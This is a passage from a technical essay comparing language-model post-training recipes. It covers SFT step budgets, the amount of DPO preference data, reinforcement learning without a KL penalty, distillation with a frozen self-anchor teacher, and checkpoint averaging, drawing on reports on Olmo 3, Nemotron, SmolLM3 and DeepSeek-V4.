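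SFT still runs for only a few epochs. The Olmo developers trained for two epochs to avoid overfitting, down from three for the first model in the series, described in *OLMo* (2024). But an epoch of a modern dataset can take many updates. Olmo 3 Think 7B trained on about 45 billion tokens in batches of one million, which takes at least 45,000 updates, compared with 313 updates for ten epochs of LIMA's training.

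The learning rate rose too, from 0.000002 for the first OLMo to between 0.00005 and 0.0001 for the Think models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) had already reported that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than those in a recipe written for Llama 3.1. A learning rate that suits one base model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

The step budgets for Olmo 3 Think 7B are unequal across training stages. The figures for SFT and DPO are based on the assumption that the learning rate falls linearly to zero.

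| Stage | Updates | Peak learning rate | Step budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45,000 | 0.00005 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 1,172 | 0.00000008 | 0.00005 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,400 | 0.000001 | 0.0014 |

SFT can change the weights substantially, but the later stages can barely move them. The small number of steps in those stages is itself a tight constraint, with or without a penalty.

The number of tokens, like the number of epochs, is a poor guide to the step budget. The first SFT stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra used up to 60 billion tokens, more than Olmo 3 Think 7B, but each batch held about 19 million, so the stage took only 3,200 updates. A second stage added 300. Because the learning rates were also lower, the total step budget was about 0.027, roughly a fortieth of Olmo's.

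K2-Horizon has by far the longest SFT of these models, measured in tokens. After reinforcement learning, its developers looked for gaps in performance and trained on another 250 to 330 billion tokens to close them. They kept most of the settings from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The 7B model was trained on more than five times as many tokens as Olmo 3 Think 7B in about an eighteenth of the updates, because each of its 2,500 updates used 100 million tokens.

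The K2-Horizon developers held the learning rate constant for at least the first 80% of the run and then lowered it to a tenth of its peak. This schedule makes it easier to decide late how long to train, because training before the decay is the same whatever the final length, and the decay can start from any checkpoint saved during that phase.

Hugging Face also trained SmolLM3 at length before SFT, for four epochs on 35 billion tokens of reasoning examples. It then trained the model for four epochs on 1.8 billion tokens of SFT data. In both cases, the long runs were meant to add abilities as well as teach the model a response format.

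### How much preference data to use

Preference tuning is still brief. The first OLMo had three epochs of DPO, and Olmo 3 had one. Olmo 3's developers tried a range of dataset sizes as well as learning rates, and in a one-epoch run, changing the dataset size also changes the number of updates.

In the developers' ablation, scores on AlpacaEval (chat) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) rose until the model had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data did not help or lowered the scores. They concluded that early stopping is important in preference tuning. The declines agree with those that Rafailov and colleagues measured within one epoch. However, a single stopping point may not suit every skill, because scores on a 2024 mathematics competition were still rising when the other two began to fall.

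The final models still used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs. The developers had changed the data mixture and chose the size by overall results, so they could not directly apply the earlier peak as a limit.

The DPO coefficient also rose, from $\beta=0.1$ to $\beta=5$, but the two values are on different scales because Olmo 3 divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For two responses of 5,000 tokens each, a coefficient of 5 has the same effect as 0.001 in ordinary DPO.

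Another ablation compared DPO with more SFT on an intermediate Olmo 3 model, which had averaged 70.3% on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered the score on every benchmark and reduced the average to 64.5%. DPO, which paired the same responses with much worse ones, raised the average to 72.9%. The developers suspect that the preferred responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. Stopping the extra SFT sooner could have limited the decline, but switching to DPO improved the model using the same preferred responses.

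### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

The Olmo developers removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning to allow larger changes to the model, and they describe this as common practice. They report that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimization nor instability, but they give no scores alongside this claim.

These recipes kept clipping, which limits individual updates by removing the incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.272 times its value under a recent version of the model. Clipping does not keep the model near its starting point, because the recent version also changes during training. Ten updates that each reached the limit would make the token about 11 times as likely.

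The scores of the Instruct models before and after reinforcement learning show that some abilities declined.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 20.4 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 20.7 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 43.3 | 40.9 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 89.9 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

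The smaller model lost almost a third of its factual recall score. A KL penalty or an earlier checkpoint might have prevented some of this, but we cannot tell from the scores which would have worked better. The 7B reasoning model lost only one point on the same test, so dropping the penalty does not inevitably cause such a large loss.

Tool-N1 kept a KL penalty and trained for seven epochs. Its developers chose the coefficient of 0.001 by grid search for stable and efficient training. Such a small coefficient hardly limits how far the model can end up from its starting point, because with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound given earlier for penalized reinforcement learning allows an average KL of up to 1,000 per response. The penalty can still influence the path the model takes during training, since Riemer and colleagues nearly halved forgetting in supervised fine-tuning with a coefficient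 of the same size.

Reinforcement learning runs have also become longer. After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, which had trained for 750 steps, the developers continued the run to 2,300 steps. The score on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 89.0% to 93.8%, and on IFBench, a less familiar test of the same skill, from 47.6% to 68.1%. Limited computing resources ended the longer run before performance had leveled off. The run trained this skill directly, so the gains are not evidence about retention.

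The benefit of longer training was less clear in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). Further reinforcement learning kept improving coverage scores, but not the official benchmark scores, which apply a threshold. A model can complete more of each task without crossing the threshold on any more tasks. The developers do not know whether a longer run would have raised the official scores.

### Mixed tasks and a frozen teacher

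Some developers try to prevent forgetting through their choice of training data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes Nvidia's first use of reinforcement learning on all its training environments at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) shows benchmark scores for a wide range of skills rising steadily during that run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a larger model, explains that a model is less likely to get worse at any one task when every update reflects the whole set.

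The Olmo developers compared training only on instruction following with training on a mixture of data. In the instruction-only run, chat scores fell as instruction-following scores rose. The mixed run reached similar instruction-following scores and kept its chat performance. Like replay, mixing data changes the training path without measuring distance from the starting model.

Other developers train specialists separately and combine them through on-policy distillation, in which a student generates responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. DeepSeek-V4 uses this method in place of a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. Its loss is

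$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is the teacher for one area and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. The divergence pulls the student toward the specialists. But if one teacher were a frozen copy of the starting model, its term would be the same KL penalty that Olmo 3 dropped.

One of the teachers used to train Nemotron 3.5 Super is a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint, which the developers call a self-anchor. Prompts in a specialist teacher's area go to that specialist, and the rest go to the self-anchor. The self-anchor has no effect while the student matches it and pulls the student back when it drifts. This penalty therefore applies mainly where the developers want no change, which avoids much of the conflict between a KL penalty and new learning.

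This distillation was also very short. The developers took the checkpoint after 30 steps of the first stage and ran the second stage from there for 40 steps, which was one pass over its prompts. The learning rates were 0.000002 and 0.000003, respectively, so the step budget was at most about 0.00018. The recipe used the penalty in addition to a short run.

### Choosing and averaging checkpoints

The Olmo developers chose among SFT and DPO checkpoints by benchmark scores, and then by asking the models a set of questions and judging the answers themselves. They used these "vibe tests", as they call them, at the end of reinforcement learning too, to look for problems the benchmarks might miss. For the Instruct models, they also considered response length, because longer responses can raise math scores while making the model less pleasant to use.

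The highest-scoring checkpoint was not always the best one to train further. Limiting the length of responses during DPO lowered some scores, but reinforcement learning then improved the model more steadily. Runs that started from a higher-scoring DPO checkpoint trained without length control tended to become unstable or get worse sooner.

For Olmo 3 Think 32B, the developers averaged the weights from two SFT runs with different learning rates. If both runs start at $w_0$ and end at $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the first has weight $c$ in the average, then

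$$\|c\,w_A+(1-c)\,w_B-w_0\| \le c\,\|w_A-w_0\|+(1-c)\,\|w_B-w_0\|$$

The average of two runs from the same starting weights is never farther from those weights than the more distant run. If the runs move equally far in perpendicular directions, their midpoint is 71% as far from the start as either run. Averaging can therefore pull the model toward the starting weights even when the developer does it only to improve scores.

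Hugging Face averaged checkpoints to recover SmolLM3's lost ability to handle long documents. The developers traced most of the decline to the reasoning stage before SFT. They averaged several checkpoints from preference tuning, then combined the result, at a weight of 0.9, with a mid-training checkpoint that still handled long documents well, at a weight of 0.1. This restored the base model's score on RULER, a long-context test, for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

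As with the interpolated image models, the quadratic model does not fully explain the recovery. Under that model, moving a tenth of the way back would remove only 19% of the increase in loss ($1-0.9^2=0.19$). The test score may be very sensitive to small changes in loss, or averaging the preference-tuned checkpoints may also have helped.

### Why developers choose these settings

The need to save compute and time explains some of these choices better than retention does. Reinforcement learning took too much compute for the Olmo developers to test every option, so they reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B one. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on software engineering in a separate stage because those tasks are slow to run, even though its developers expected joint training to reduce forgetting. Leaving out a KL penalty also avoids running a second model on every response.

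Training recipes reuse settings from earlier work, so they are not independent of one another. The Olmo developers trained DPO for one epoch because earlier work had done so. DeepSeek kept its reinforcement learning settings for the specialists close to those of its own previous models. Ten recipes with the same setting may all come from one experiment, or from a convention that nobody has tested recently.

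Comparing successive models from one developer does not show what caused an improvement. The base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs all changed between the first OLMo and Olmo 3, so only a controlled comparison of the kind described earlier could separate their effects.

Even when developers run such tests, they may not publish them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) warns that reports usually show only what worked. If a recipe has no penalty, the developer may have found that one did harm, found that it made no difference and left it out to save compute, or never tried one.
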